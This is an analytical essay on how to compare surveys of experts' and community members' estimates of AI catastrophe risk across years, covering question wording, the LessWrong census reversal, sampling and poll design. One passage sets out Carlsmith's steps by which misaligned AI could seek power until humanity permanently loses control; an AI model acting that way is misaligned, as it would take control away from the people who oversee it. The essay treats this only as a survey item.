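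The guests had changed too, as the 2024 organisers chose attendees with a particular focus on effective altruism's branding and funding. Rethink Priorities warned that such changes could explain why average agreement with the statement "We should promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas" fell by more than one point on a seven-point scale. Respondents in 2024 had only 30 minutes, and some thought they might have answered differently with more time.

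Answers about resources would be a poor guide to p(doom) even if the questions matched perfectly, because a person can think a danger is large and still want the next dollar to go somewhere more neglected. Respondents at the 2026 summit gave a median risk of 25%, but leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, averaging −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. One critic said the wording also confused people, and suspected that some guests had imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others had imagined a fixed one and had to take money from something.

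### How to match two questions

There are no answers to the same question from earlier meetings, so the 2026 figure can only be compared with answers to a different one. Michael Aird made this kind of comparison informally in 2021, when he compared Bensinger's numbers with older estimates in the discussion under *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. He noted that Joe Carlsmith's estimate covered only one type of scenario before 2070, and that Toby Ord's covered the next hundred years, although Ord saw a substantial chance that AGI would come later. Aird said most of the estimates were not directly comparable and advised readers to take the results with "oodles of salt".

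A more careful version has four steps:

1. Copy out both questions in full, with any notes and definitions that respondents saw. A summary such as "p(doom) by 2100" is not enough.
2. Separate each question into its parts: the outcome, the permitted causes, the deadline, and anything that respondents should take for granted.
3. For each part that differs, think of a specific future that counts under one question but not the other. This shows which way the difference pushes the later number.
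4. Estimate the size of each push from other data, or give a range if there is no good evidence.

The third step rests on a simple piece of probability. Let *A* be the set of futures that count under the earlier question and *B* the set that count under the later one. For a person whose views don't change,

P(*B*) − P(*A*) = P(*B* but not *A*) − P(*A* but not *B*)

If every future in *A* is also in *B*, the last term is zero and the later answer cannot be lower than the earlier one. If each set contains futures that the other lacks, one term raises the later answer and the other lowers it, so the sizes of the two terms determine which answer is higher.

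Hana, an invented researcher, holds the same views in 2021 and 2026. She puts a 30% chance on misaligned AI destroying most of the future's value. Of those 30 percentage points, 20 are for humans dying out or permanently losing control before 2100, 6 are for the same happening after 2100, and 4 are for humans staying in charge of a future far less valuable than it could have been. She also puts a 3% chance on extinction by pandemic or nuclear war before 2100, and a 2% chance on a dictatorship that uses obedient AI to stay in power forever.

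Hana answers 30% on Bensinger's misalignment question. On the 2026 question, she leaves out the 6 and 4 points and adds the 3 and 2 points, which gives 25%. In the formula, the difference is 5 − 10 = −5 points. If she gave the dictatorship a 12% chance instead of 2%, she would have answered 35% in 2026, and her estimate would have appeared to rise.

### Matching 2021 with 2026

The table sets the 2026 question beside the two from *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*.

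| Part of the question | May 2021 | February 2026 | Effect on the 2026 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The future is worth drastically less than it could have been | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Mostly lower |
| Cause (misalignment question) | AI not doing what its deployers intended | Any | Higher |
| Cause (safety-research question) | Too little technical safety research | Any | Higher |
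| Deadline | None | 2100 | Lower |

The outcome row is marked "mostly" because each wording includes futures that the other leaves out. Several 2021 respondents counted outcomes that involve neither extinction nor, on most readings, disempowerment. One who answered 15% and 50% included futures in which AI shapes human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them. Another, who answered 10% and 50%, included worlds where nobody ever develops sufficiently advanced AI. A third asked whether the misalignment question meant a comparison with a world where AI does what its deployers want or with one where humanity makes a serious effort at alignment, and chose the former.

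In the other direction, some 2026 respondents count permanent control by a benevolent AI as disempowerment, though it might lose little of the future's value. Such futures probably form a smaller category than those that only the 2021 wording includes. No survey has measured either category, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues provides some evidence of how much a deadline lowers estimates. Its median and mean for the next 50 years were both about half of those with no time limit. The year 2100 was 79 years away in May 2021, so that deadline should lower estimates by at most half, which turns Bensinger's 30% into 15–30%. By 2026 the deadline probably mattered less to respondents, because even the latest date anyone gave for a 50% chance of AGI leaves 55 years before the century ends.

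Matching the questions by cause is harder. Some of the risk that the 2026 question adds is unrelated to AI. Ord estimated the risk at about 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. If those risks are independent of the AI risk, they raise the total from 15–30% to about 18–32%. The rest of the added risk comes from AI that does what somebody wants. A permanent authoritarian state built on AI could well count as disempowerment, but Bensinger's misalignment question excludes it as long as the AI obeys its owners. In 2026, 43 of the 59 guests wanted more resources devoted to this danger.

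The 2020 survey gives a rough idea of how much this might add. Its median respondent put half of the total risk from AI on three scenarios involving misaligned AI, leaving the other half for war, misuse and everything else. If Bensinger's respondents divided the risk the same way, including all AI risks would double the 15–30% to 30–60%. Doubling is surely too much, since some of the other scenarios wouldn't end in extinction or disempowerment, and Bensinger's respondents may have already included some of them.

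After the questions are matched, the 2021 misalignment median corresponds to anything from below 18% to about 60%. The calculation multiplies and adds medians, which is only approximately valid, and the top of the range depends on an assumption that is probably wrong. Even the narrower range of 18–32% contains 25%, so the apparent fall from 30% to 25% could really be a rise or a larger fall.

Using the safety-research question's 20% as the baseline doesn't help, because that question leaves out catastrophes that would have happened even after an enormous research effort, and respondents disagreed about how likely those were. The respondent who answered 20% to it and 90% to the misalignment question thought that adequate technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. For someone with those views, the 2026 question is much closer to the misalignment question than to the safety-research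 question. Someone who expected a huge research effort to prevent nearly all catastrophes might give almost the same answer to both. The apparent rise from 20% to 25% may therefore come entirely from the 2026 question's broader wording.

The 2020 survey looks like a better match in one respect, because its definition already includes war and misuse. Its medians of 5% within 50 years and 10% at any time suggest 5–10% by 2100, or about 8–13% with Ord's pandemic and nuclear figures added. The 2026 survey's 25% is at least 12 points higher. This rise doesn't show that concern grew, however, because the surveys still differ in their mix of organisations and list of answer options, which probably held the 2020 median down.

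So the step from 20–30% to 25% can't show whether opinion moved, or in which direction. It does make some large changes unlikely among the kinds of people these organisers invite. If most of them had concluded by early 2026 that advanced AI was almost certainly safe, the median would have fallen to a few percent, and if most had come to think catastrophe was nearly inevitable, it would have risen far above 50%. The adjustments are too small to hide either change, but a shift of ten points in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

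The organisers could have avoided most of this uncertainty by adding Bensinger's misalignment question, word for word, to the 2026 questionnaire. The difference between each respondent's two answers would have shown how much the wording mattered.

### Objections to the guest list and the memos

Critics argued that the 59 respondents came too heavily from one circle. The first commenter to raise this said the guests were heavily selected for agreement with "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views. Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley, and Trajan House is an Oxford building that has housed several effective altruist organisations. The commenter guessed that this circle represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and said that organisers invite people partly for their ideas, give them memos by central figures in the same group, poll them, and then report that the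 field's leaders agree.

An organiser agreed that the guests leaned this way and said this was because the event was about existential risk. Another commenter replied that this missed the point because other groups care about existential risk too, and listed five: MIRI's circle, the Pause AI campaign to halt advanced AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and Anthropic's circle. A summit attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented.

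Including the missing groups could raise or lower the median, depending on the group. *aog's shortform*, a LessWrong post, describes a circle around MIRI, LessWrong and Pause AI, united by a high p(doom) and a wish to pause or stop AI development. It contrasts them with a second circle around Constellation, Anthropic, and the research groups Redwood and METR, which concentrates on practical safety techniques. Bensinger's MIRI respondents averaged 80% on the misalignment question, so a summit with more people like them would probably have produced a higher median. More academic machine-learning researchers would probably have lowered it, since AI researchers in general tend to give lower estimates.

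The published quartiles allow a rough estimate of how much the missing groups could have changed the median. Adding 30 hypothetical guests to the 59 would make them about a third of the new total. If all 30 answered above 50%, the median would rise from 25% to about 50%. If all 30 answered below 14%, it would fall to about 14%. The true effect is probably smaller, because real groups would not agree so closely and some members of the missing groups did attend. Still, a different guest list could shift the median by more than the five points separating it from each of the 2021 figures.

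The commenter who listed the five groups was less concerned about attendance than about who represented each group. They thought a better test of variety was whether the organisers invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, such as MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score. They also thought that guests at such a large gathering vary too much in influence for their average to be the view of "AI safety leaders". CEA's description of its 2023 guests as a deliberate mixture supports this point.

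Other readers objected that people who consider AI dangerous are more likely to become AI safety leaders, and that the same probably holds for people who expect AGI soon. The organisers had already said that their sample probably leaned towards people who had concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. One reader gave little weight to anonymous experts. Anonymity makes the guest list harder to judge. For the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, CEA published the names of most of the people it had invited in time for the survey, so outsiders could see who was missing.

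The memos may also have influenced the answers. According to the first critic, widely read memos by high-status members of the community had promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority, and the organisers had put them on the reading list. Respondents then supported more resources for that risk more strongly than for any other category, with an average of +0.78 on the scale from −2 to +2.

The organiser agreed that some talks and popular memos had stressed this risk, and that some people took the survey after reading them. But the organisers chose which memos to highlight only at the start, and soon began ranking memos by guests' votes. Memos about the risks from aligned AI did well in the voting, while some of the highlighted memos got fewer votes. The organiser also thought that many guests had formed their opinions long before, since disagreements over resources were part of the reason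 for the survey. Many had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, though the organiser lacked complete data on this. The organiser thought the effect was real but smaller than the critic implied.

The votes are weak evidence, because guests chosen for similar opinions would vote for memos that match those opinions. The timing of the answers would be better evidence. If the organisers recorded when each person replied, they could compare answers given before the memos appeared with answers given afterwards. A large gap would support the critic, although people who replied late might also differ in other ways from those who replied early.

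The memo objection is stronger for the resource questions than for the 25% risk estimate. Reading about AI-backed dictatorships gives someone a direct reason to ask for more work on them. It could also have raised the risk estimate, since a permanent dictatorship might count as disempowerment, but only for people who hadn't already included it. Critics' main complaint about the overall write-up was that it presented the guests as agreeing. The organiser replied that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views and that the summary had conveyed this. On the probability of catastrophe, at least, the answers did vary widely, from 5% to 95%.

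## Following one question across years: the LessWrong census

The organisers of the 2026 summit have no earlier answers to compare with their 25%, but the LessWrong census repeats one question year after year. Since at least 2011, readers have estimated humanity's chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. In 2024 the organiser reversed the question, so a high answer now means danger instead of safety. Comparing the published medians without adjusting for this would suggest a huge change of opinion that never happened.

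### Who runs the census and who takes it

According to *The LessWrong Community Census*, an overview on the site, Scott Alexander started the census and other volunteers took over when he stopped. Since early 2023, a LessWrong member who writes as Screwtape has run it. Screwtape coordinates meetups for Astral Codex Ten readers but doesn't work for LessWrong, and the recent rounds have "unofficial" in their titles. The opening dates below come from LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of survey posts.

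| Round | Opened | Organiser | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | May 2009 | Scott Alexander | 166 |
| 2011 | November 2011 | Scott Alexander | 1,090 |
| 2012 | November 2012 | Scott Alexander | 1,195 |
| 2013 | November 2013 | Scott Alexander | 1,636 |
| 2014 | October 2014 | Scott Alexander | 1,503 |
| 2016 | March 2016 | Members writing as Elo and namespace | 3,083 |
| 2017 | September 2017 | namespace | about 300 |
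| 2020 | June 2020 | B Jacobs | 61 |
| 2022 | January 2023 | Screwtape | 186 |
| 2023 | December 2023 | Screwtape | 558 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | Screwtape | 279 |

Despite its name, the 2022 round opened on 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and closed before GPT-4 came out. No round had taken place since June 2020, so the census has no data on what LessWrong readers thought in the two years before ChatGPT.

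Turnout depends heavily on advertising. In early 2023, 172 of the 186 responses arrived in the first week and only four in the last two weeks. For the December 2023 round, Screwtape asked people to announce the census on different days and tracked the daily count. Mentions on two podcasts, *The Mindkiller* and *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, on 11 December produced a higher spike than the banner LessWrong put on its front page on 28 December, but the banner's effect lasted longer and brought in a similar total. In 2024 Screwtape promoted the census less, and the number of respondents halved.

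The census's intended population is also loosely defined. *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023), the invitation to the December 2023 round, was open to people who post on the site, those who only read it, and those who rarely visit but follow other blogs in the same circle. About three-quarters of that year's respondents found the link on LessWrong and a sixth on the chat service Discord. The 2016 round, by far the largest, was presented as a survey of the LessWrong "diaspora", the blogs and groups that grew out of the site. In *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025), Screwtape proposed to cover much of the diaspora again. A change in the median between rounds may therefore come from a change in where the organiser advertised.

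### A question that changed direction

Respondents type a percentage from 0 to 100. In 2011 they estimated the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people, so a higher answer was more optimistic. Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* gives a median of 80% and a mean of 67.6%.

Later rounds kept this wording but put it under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risk", which makes a high number look pessimistic. Screwtape noticed the conflict while analysing the December 2023 results and changed the wording to match the heading in the next round. Respondents in 2024 estimated the probability that the human race "will NOT make it to 2100 without any catastrophe" of that size, and the question appears in the results as "Global catastrophic risk, fixed".

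The 2014 answers are probably chances of survival, not of catastrophe. Alexander's *2014 Survey Results* (2015) gives a median of 80 under the misleading heading, without the full question. Respondents who thought well of MIRI's mission gave lower numbers than others (a correlation of −0.17), and so did people who donated more to MIRI and a related training organisation (−0.13). This pattern makes sense if the numbers are chances of survival, because MIRI's supporters would then be the more worried respondents. Alexander, who ran the survey, found it weird that belief in global catastrophic risk went with less agreement with typical LessWrong views, so the heading apparently misled him too.

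A comment under *2011 Survey Results* supports the survival reading. The commenter combined three measures of how closely 822 respondents were tied to LessWrong: their karma (a score based on other members' votes), their years in the community, and how much they had read of the Sequences, a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Respondents with closer ties gave lower chances of survival and were more likely to name "unfriendly AI", meaning AI with goals hostile to human interests, as the most likely cause of disaster. The 2014 correlations show the same pattern.

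*2022 Survey Results* also gives only the question's heading, with a median of 70. When Screwtape later compared the question across years, he mentioned a change of heading but no switch between asking about survival and asking about catastrophe, so the 70 is probably a chance of survival too. If it were a chance of catastrophe, the median would have fallen from 70% in February 2023 to 35% in December.

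The series below leaves out 2016, the largest round, because the file Screwtape had for that year doesn't label its twelve probability questions. Screwtape could only assume that they followed the usual order.

The chance of catastrophe is 100% minus the chance of survival. The same subtraction converts the mean, median and quartiles, but the 25th and 75th percentiles also swap places. For example, the 2023 quartiles of 30% and 80% for survival become 20% and 70% for catastrophe.

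| Round | A high answer meant | Published median | Median chance of catastrophe | Middle half of answers | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Survival | 80% | 20% | 10–50% | 32% | not stated |
| 2014 | Survival | 80% | 20% | 10–45% | 28% | 1,394 |
| 2022 | Survival | 70% | 30% | 12–70% | 41% | 161 |
| 2023 | Survival | 65% | 35% | 20–70% | 42% | 493 |
| 2024 | Catastrophe | 30% | 30% | 10–65% | 39% | 236 |

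The three columns after the published median all give chances of catastrophe. The median chance of catastrophe fell from 35% to 30% in a single year, but the published median went from 65% to 30% because the question changed from asking about survival to asking about catastrophe. Readers who trust the heading would see a large fall in the estimated risk and might credit better safety work, while those who know only the old wording would see a large fall in the estimated chance of survival and might blame the latest models.

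The 2025 census opened in December 2025 and was due to stay open until at least 7 January 2026. Screwtape started its draft by copying the 2024 questions, so the catastrophe question probably kept its new direction. But one 2024 respondent had asked for a version with no negations instead of two, and Screwtape may have made that change. The exact wording is worth checking before adding a 2025 figure to the table.

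### What the corrected series shows

The typical estimate changed little between February 2023 and December 2024, although OpenAI released GPT-4 and its first reasoning model in that time. The median went from 30% to 35% and back to 30%, and the means stayed within four points of each other. If the 2023 and 2024 respondents were random draws from one unchanging population, their means would differ by the observed 3.7 points or more about one time in seven.

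Misreading could also explain the small fall in 2024. Suppose that before the fix a share *m* of respondents looked only at the heading and gave their chance of catastrophe, while everyone else gave their chance of survival. If the true mean chance of survival was *S*, the published mean would be

(1 − *m*) × *S* + *m* × (100 − *S*)

If *S* is 61.3%, as the 2024 answers imply, the published means of 59.2% for 2022 and 57.6% for 2023 correspond to an *m* of about 9% and 16%, respectively. So if roughly one respondent in eight misread the question in those rounds, opinion need not have changed. People may have misread the 2024 version as well, since anyone who missed the "NOT" would have answered in the old direction.

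Asking both versions in 2024 would have settled this, and Screwtape favoured that approach when a respondent suggested rewording another long-standing question.

The median probability of catastrophe was 20% in both 2011 and 2014, and it has been at least 30% in every round since the census returned in 2023. The mean rose by 13 points between 2014 and the 2022 round, too much to be due to chance. The series therefore supports a rise between late 2014 and early 2023, but shows no clear change since.

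The rise is slightly larger than it looks, because the deadline stays at 2100 while the years pass. About 85 years remained in October 2014, and about 77 in early 2023. With a constant yearly risk, a 20% chance over 85 years would fall to about 18% over 77 years. The median instead rose to 30%, so the implied yearly risk went from about 0.26% to 0.46%.

### How much of the rise is about AI?

The question covers catastrophes from every cause, so a 30% median is not a p(doom). The COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine both began between the 2014 and 2022 rounds, and either could have raised people's estimates without any change in their views on AI. The question also differs from p(doom) in the outcome it counts. A plague that killed 95% of people would count even if the survivors rebuilt civilisation, but an AI takeover that left most people alive would not.

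Early rounds included a question about which type of catastrophe was most likely, and AI was not the most popular answer in any of the three rounds below.

| Round | Unfriendly AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 16.5% | 17.8% | 13.9% |
| 2012 | 13.5% | 23.0% | 13.1% |
| 2014 | 16.2% | 20.6% | 15.8% |

These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how much of the 20% median came from AI. Someone who put 6% on AI and 7% on an engineered pandemic would have chosen the pandemic. The question would be useful today, because a large jump in the AI share would show where the extra worry came from. It does not appear in the published results of the 2022, 2023 or 2024 rounds, and none of their probability questions isolates the risk from AI.

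The census has a long-running question about the year in which respondents expect the Singularity. The term usually means a point at which AI smarter than humans changes the world faster than people can follow.

| Round | Median year | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2080 | 2050–2150 |
| 2014 | 2090 | 2060–2150 |
| 2022 | 2043 | 2035–2060 |
| 2023 | 2040 | 2033–2060 |
| 2024 | 2040 | 2032–2060 |

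The median date moved 47 years closer between 2014 and the 2022 round, and only three years closer after that. Like the catastrophe series, it changed substantially once before February 2023 and little afterwards. Medians are the only sensible summary because a few people always give absurd dates. The 2022 mean was the year 9476 until Screwtape removed three answers.

Earlier dates could raise the catastrophe estimates by themselves, through the 2100 deadline. Take Ivo, an invented respondent who always thinks that the Singularity, if it comes, has a 25% chance of killing almost everyone. He also puts 10% on other causes. In 2014 he gives the Singularity a 40% chance of arriving before 2100, and in 2023 he gives it an 80% chance. Ignoring the small overlap between the two kinds of disaster, his answers are

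2014: 0.4 × 25% + 10% = 20%

2023: 0.8 × 25% + 10% = 30%

Ivo's answers match the census medians for 2014 and the 2022 round, but he thinks AI is as dangerous as before and has only changed his mind about when it will arrive. Respondents in 2014 could also have changed their answers for this reason alone, since at least a quarter of them expected the Singularity in 2150 or later, after the period that the catastrophe question covers. By early 2023, three-quarters expected it by 2060.

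Other questions about AI appeared only in some years. They reflect how closely respondents followed the technology but don't measure how much they feared it. In December 2023 the median respondent expected AI to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2030, and gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024. OpenAI released it in August 2025. In 2024 Screwtape added questions about language model use, and 59% of respondents reported using the models at least daily. Screwtape dropped these questions from the 2025 draft.

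The people answering also changed. In 2014 about 3% of respondents worked in or studied AI, compared with 18% in the 2022 round and 15% in 2024. The share who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences rose from 28% in 2014 to about 40% in each of the recent rounds. Screwtape suspected that a smaller census reaches mainly the most devoted readers. In 2011, respondents with closer ties to LessWrong tended to give lower chances of survival, so some of the ten-point rise is probably due to the change in who answered, though how much is unknown. In the December 2023 round only 31% of respondents said they had taken an earlier census, and a personal ID key links the answers of only some of them across years.

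### Wide spreads and joke answers

Respondents within a single round disagree so much that the median describes few of them. In the 2022 round, a quarter of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 12% or less, and another quarter put it at 70% or more. The median was 30%, but with only 161 such scattered answers, it could easily have been 25% or 40% in another sample of the same readership. Over the years, the 75th percentile has risen more than the 25th, which was 10% in 2011, 2014 and 2024.

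Joke answers are a smaller problem, though they can distort a mean. Screwtape includes an absurd question in each round to catch them. The 2022 question was whether shape-shifting lizard people secretly control the world, and nobody gave a probability above 7%. The next round's question was whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus. Two people answered about 100% and one answered 69.42%. The mean among 513 respondents was 0.9%, more than half of it from those three answers, and the median was zero.

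The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, can reveal unreported bad entries. If every answer lies between 0 and 100 and the mean is *M*, the standard deviation cannot exceed the square root of *M* × (100 − *M*). The 2023 question on global warming had a mean of 90.9, which gives a maximum of about 29. Its published standard deviation is 44.9, so at least one person must have entered a number outside the allowed range. The catastrophe question passes this check, with a standard deviation of 32.9 against a maximum of 49.

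Answers typed as decimals instead of percentages matter more for the catastrophe series, because the question switched from the chance of survival to the chance of catastrophe in 2024, which reversed the direction of the error. In 2023, a respondent who meant a 70% chance of survival but typed 0.7 was recorded as giving a 99.3% chance of catastrophe. In 2024, the same person would type 0.3 and be recorded as giving a 0.3% chance. Eight people in 2023 said they would not follow the instructions, although one of them then did. If the other seven made this mistake, they raised that year's mean chance of catastrophe by about one point. In 2024, four people gave 0.5 as the probability that a fair coin comes up heads. Four such mistakes on the catastrophe question would have lowered the mean by half a point, unless Screwtape discarded them. Together these errors could account for about two-fifths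 of the 3.7-point fall in the mean between the two rounds, but they would barely affect the medians.

### The Astral Codex Ten reader surveys

Scott Alexander's reader surveys have much larger and steadier samples than the census. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) lists 5,981 respondents and its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) lists 5,975, each about twenty times as many as the 2024 census had. The blog emails the survey to all its subscribers, so turnout depends less on who mentions it that month.

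Alexander repeats some questions exactly. The share of readers who said they had ever had long COVID, for example, was 3.1% in 2022, 3.6% in 2024 and 4.5% in 2025. His 2025 highlights also cover politics, crime, architecture and drug use, but not the risk from AI. To study that, a researcher would have to use the questionnaires and the individual answers, which Alexander published for the roughly 5,500 people each year who agreed to share them. The public files leave out or simplify some questions to protect anonymity.

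A series built from those files would cover a broader group than the census. In the 2025 survey, 13% of readers identified as a LessWronger or "rationalist", 44% said "sorta" and 44% said no. If the questionnaires repeat a question on AI risk, comparing LessWrongers with everyone else would show whether the two groups' answers changed in similar ways over time.

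## Reading volunteer surveys and forum polls

Most volunteer polls about AI catastrophe run once, and the next one has different wording and different voters. From 2020 to 2026, five of them produced headline figures of 19%, 65%, 42%, 15% and 70%, in that order. These figures can't be read as a trend because each poll asked a different question. The LessWrong census and the Astral Codex Ten reader surveys do repeat at least some of their questions.

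### How an open poll works

The organiser of an open poll can't calculate its response rate, because they can't count the readers who saw the question but didn't vote. If forty people vote, the question may have been seen by fifty readers or by five thousand.

Since April 2025, any member of the Effective Altruism Forum has been able to put a poll in a post. Voters drag their avatar along a line between two labels, such as "disagree" and "agree", and can then leave a comment. The comment shows how strongly the person voted and whether they have since changed their vote (Tremlett and Howard, 2025, *DIY debate week*). Polls stay open for seven days by default (Tremlett, 2025, *Using the EA Forum’s Poll Feature*).

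Voters in Forum polls can see who voted for what. The Forum team's first version hid the names, but Howard later wrote that people took their votes more seriously in public and liked seeing where people they recognised stood. He didn't want to offer anonymous voting because he thought people would choose it out of laziness, and anyone who needs privacy can open an anonymous account. The team mainly wanted to start conversations, and public votes seem to help with that.

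Visible votes are a problem for measuring opinion. People with unusual views may not want their names shown beside an extreme answer, and people who are unsure may move towards the crowd. Suppose two voters at 60% arrive first, followed by eight who privately believe 20%. If each of the eight moves a quarter of the way from their own view to the average so far, the final mean is 32% instead of 28%, and the median is about 26% instead of 20%. The answers are also closer together than the voters' private opinions.

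It is hard to say how much seeing earlier votes influences Forum voters. In *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective*, the Forum team reported that people voted throughout the week, but more towards the start, and that first votes far outnumbered changed votes. Earlier votes could still have had an influence, because late voters could have looked at them before voting at all. Comparing early votes with late ones would help only if both groups had found the poll in the same way, but the team's digest email caused a separate peak in voting.

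A voter's position on a Forum poll's agree-disagree scale may not represent a probability. In spring 2025, Forum members voted on whether AGI by 2028 was more likely than not. One voter who put the chance at perhaps 40% marked weak disagreement, but thought full disagreement was arguably the right answer because the question was already about probability. In a poll on whether bioweapons are an existential risk, one voter took the midpoint to mean a risk of about 1 in 30 and suspected that others took it to mean something like 1 in a million. It would be a mistake to treat the average of such votes as a risk estimate.

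### The survey of October 2022

In October 2022 a Forum member ran an open survey on AI risk to gather data for two essays. Forty-two people answered, and 37 of them let the organiser publish their answers. Of those, 62% had come from the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the other 14 people had come from the Forum (22%) and LessWrong (16%).

Respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe, if advanced AI is invented, at 42% on average. The self-described experts averaged 52%, but there were only 11 of them, and seven called themselves "marginally" expert. Three people who had followed the subject for 24, 39 and 40 years did not count themselves as experts, so the label reflects modesty as much as knowledge.

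The organiser also had respondents estimate the separate steps in Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. Once such AI is possible, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have strong incentives to build it.
2. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
3. Some misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways.
4. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
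5. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps hold, so multiplying the five gives the overall risk. The result was 22% for all respondents and 29% for the experts, roughly half the risk each group gave when asked for it directly.

One likely reason for the gap is that small differences in each step compound when multiplied. Five steps at 84% each give 42%, and five at 74% give 22%, so lowering each step by ten points roughly halves the total. People often give lower totals when they estimate many steps than when they estimate the whole, and it isn't clear which answer is closer to what they believe. The organiser offered another explanation, that a few very high direct answers had pulled up the mean. The geometric mean of the direct answers, which such answers affect less, came much closer to 22%.

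The two methods also covered different catastrophes. Carlsmith's steps concern AI that escapes human control, while the direct question included AI that obeys a human who wants to do harm. The organiser suspected that the steps captured only about half of what respondents feared, but saw no way to check. Respondents' own answers offer a rough check, since on average they attributed 56% of the risk to out-of-control AI:

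0.42 × 0.56 ≈ 0.24

That is very close to 22%. For the experts, the same calculation gives 0.52 × 0.73 ≈ 38%, nine points above their 29%. The difference in scope could therefore explain nearly all of the gap for the whole sample but only some of it for the experts. Both calculations multiply averages, so they are approximate.

One of the organiser's essays used the step answers to estimate a much lower risk from out-of-control AI, about 1.6%. It was an entry for a prize that the FTX Future Fund, then a large charitable funder, had offered for changing its mind about AI risk. The essay combined the step answers into thousands of synthetic forecasts and took the geometric mean of their odds. A commenter pointed out that the ordinary mean was 9.65%.

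Even that is well below 22%, probably because the synthetic forecasts mixed answers from different people. If a worried person gives 90% to each of two steps and a calm person gives 10% to each, their products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If each step's answer is instead drawn at random from the two people, the average product is only 25%. The same small survey can therefore yield a 2022 figure of 1.6%, 10%, 22% or 42%.

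### AE Studio's two surveys of 2024

AE Studio reached about nine times as many people, but its sample also depended on who saw the link. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. To qualify, alignment researchers had to have a grant, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause. In a 9 March update to its invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, AE Studio paused the donations.

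Respondents chose where their donations went, and their choices give a clue about who they were. Of the 93 alignment researchers whose answers earned a donation, 37 picked AI Safety Camp, a programme that introduces newcomers to research. One respondent had found the survey through the camp's chat group, wanted the camp to get the $40 donation because its funding was in doubt, and wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that only 7 of its 124 alignment respondents reported being involved with the camp, and that the camp's public appeal for money might explain its popularity.

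AE Studio's survey asked respondents how far they agreed with statements on a five-point scale, so none of the reported results is a probability of catastrophe. Over 60% of the alignment researchers supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", and most didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. Most also didn't expect AGI within five years. These answers can't be converted into p(doom), because someone might want a pause whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%. One reader objected that the question combined two policies, pausing and slowing. AE Studio said it had only wanted to learn whether researchers found the current pace acceptable.

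A change in the mix of respondents could easily produce a false trend in such answers. The respondent from AI Safety Camp checked the public data and found that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. If published researchers made up 70% of one survey and 40% of the next, support would rise from 61% to 67% without anyone changing their mind.

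The harshest critic of AE Studio's survey had abandoned it halfway. They found it long and thought that an unfamiliar for-profit company would put many people off. They expected the respondents to be more junior and less involved than the term "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for over a year. It also listed about two dozen organisations with at least one respondent, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

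The funding figure is a good answer to the claim that respondents weren't really researchers, but the critic's point about seniority mostly holds because only about 40% of the alignment sample had been in the field for two years or more. The list of employers shows only that at least one person from each one responded, and it doesn't include MIRI, DeepMind or CHAI, three of the organisations in Bensinger's survey.

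AE Studio's sample of effective altruists drew a similar objection. About half of the sample's donations went to animal welfare charities, but a researcher on the much larger EA Survey said that highly engaged effective altruists rank AI risk above animal welfare. AE Studio replied that the two surveys asked different things, since a person can call every cause "promising" but can't give them all top priority. It did change its heading, which had said effective altruists had "lukewarm" views on longtermism, to say they were "not collectively aligned" about it.

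### Polls on catastrophe from 2020 to 2026

A LessWrong thread in September 2020 was the forerunner of the later polls. Participants used a forecasting tool to plot their probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause over the coming years, and posted the curves as comments. The average of the eight curves posted by 26 September gave a 19.3% probability of catastrophe before 2120, with 2040 as the most dangerous year.

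These eight were not very independent. The opening post showed Michael Aird's curve as an example. One participant had assumed a 50% chance that advanced AI would turn out badly, based on the range of opinion among well-informed people. Aird replied that the published estimates he knew of averaged closer to 30%, and the participant conceded that 40% might have been better. Aird had been trying not to mention other people's figures, to avoid anchoring the thread.

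In 2022 another thread, shared between LessWrong and the Forum, had readers estimate the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe for five possible arrival dates of AGI. The site listed every vote with the voter's name, so anyone can work out the medians:

| AGI arrives | Votes | Median chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 40 | 87% |
| 2025–2030 | 42 | 74.5% |
| 2030–2040 | 43 | 65% |
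| 2040–2060 | 41 | 46% |
| After 2060 | 42 | 34% |

At least two people seem to have voted twice, once from each site, and one commenter admitted to doing so by accident. Removing the apparent duplicates lowers the medians by at most three points.

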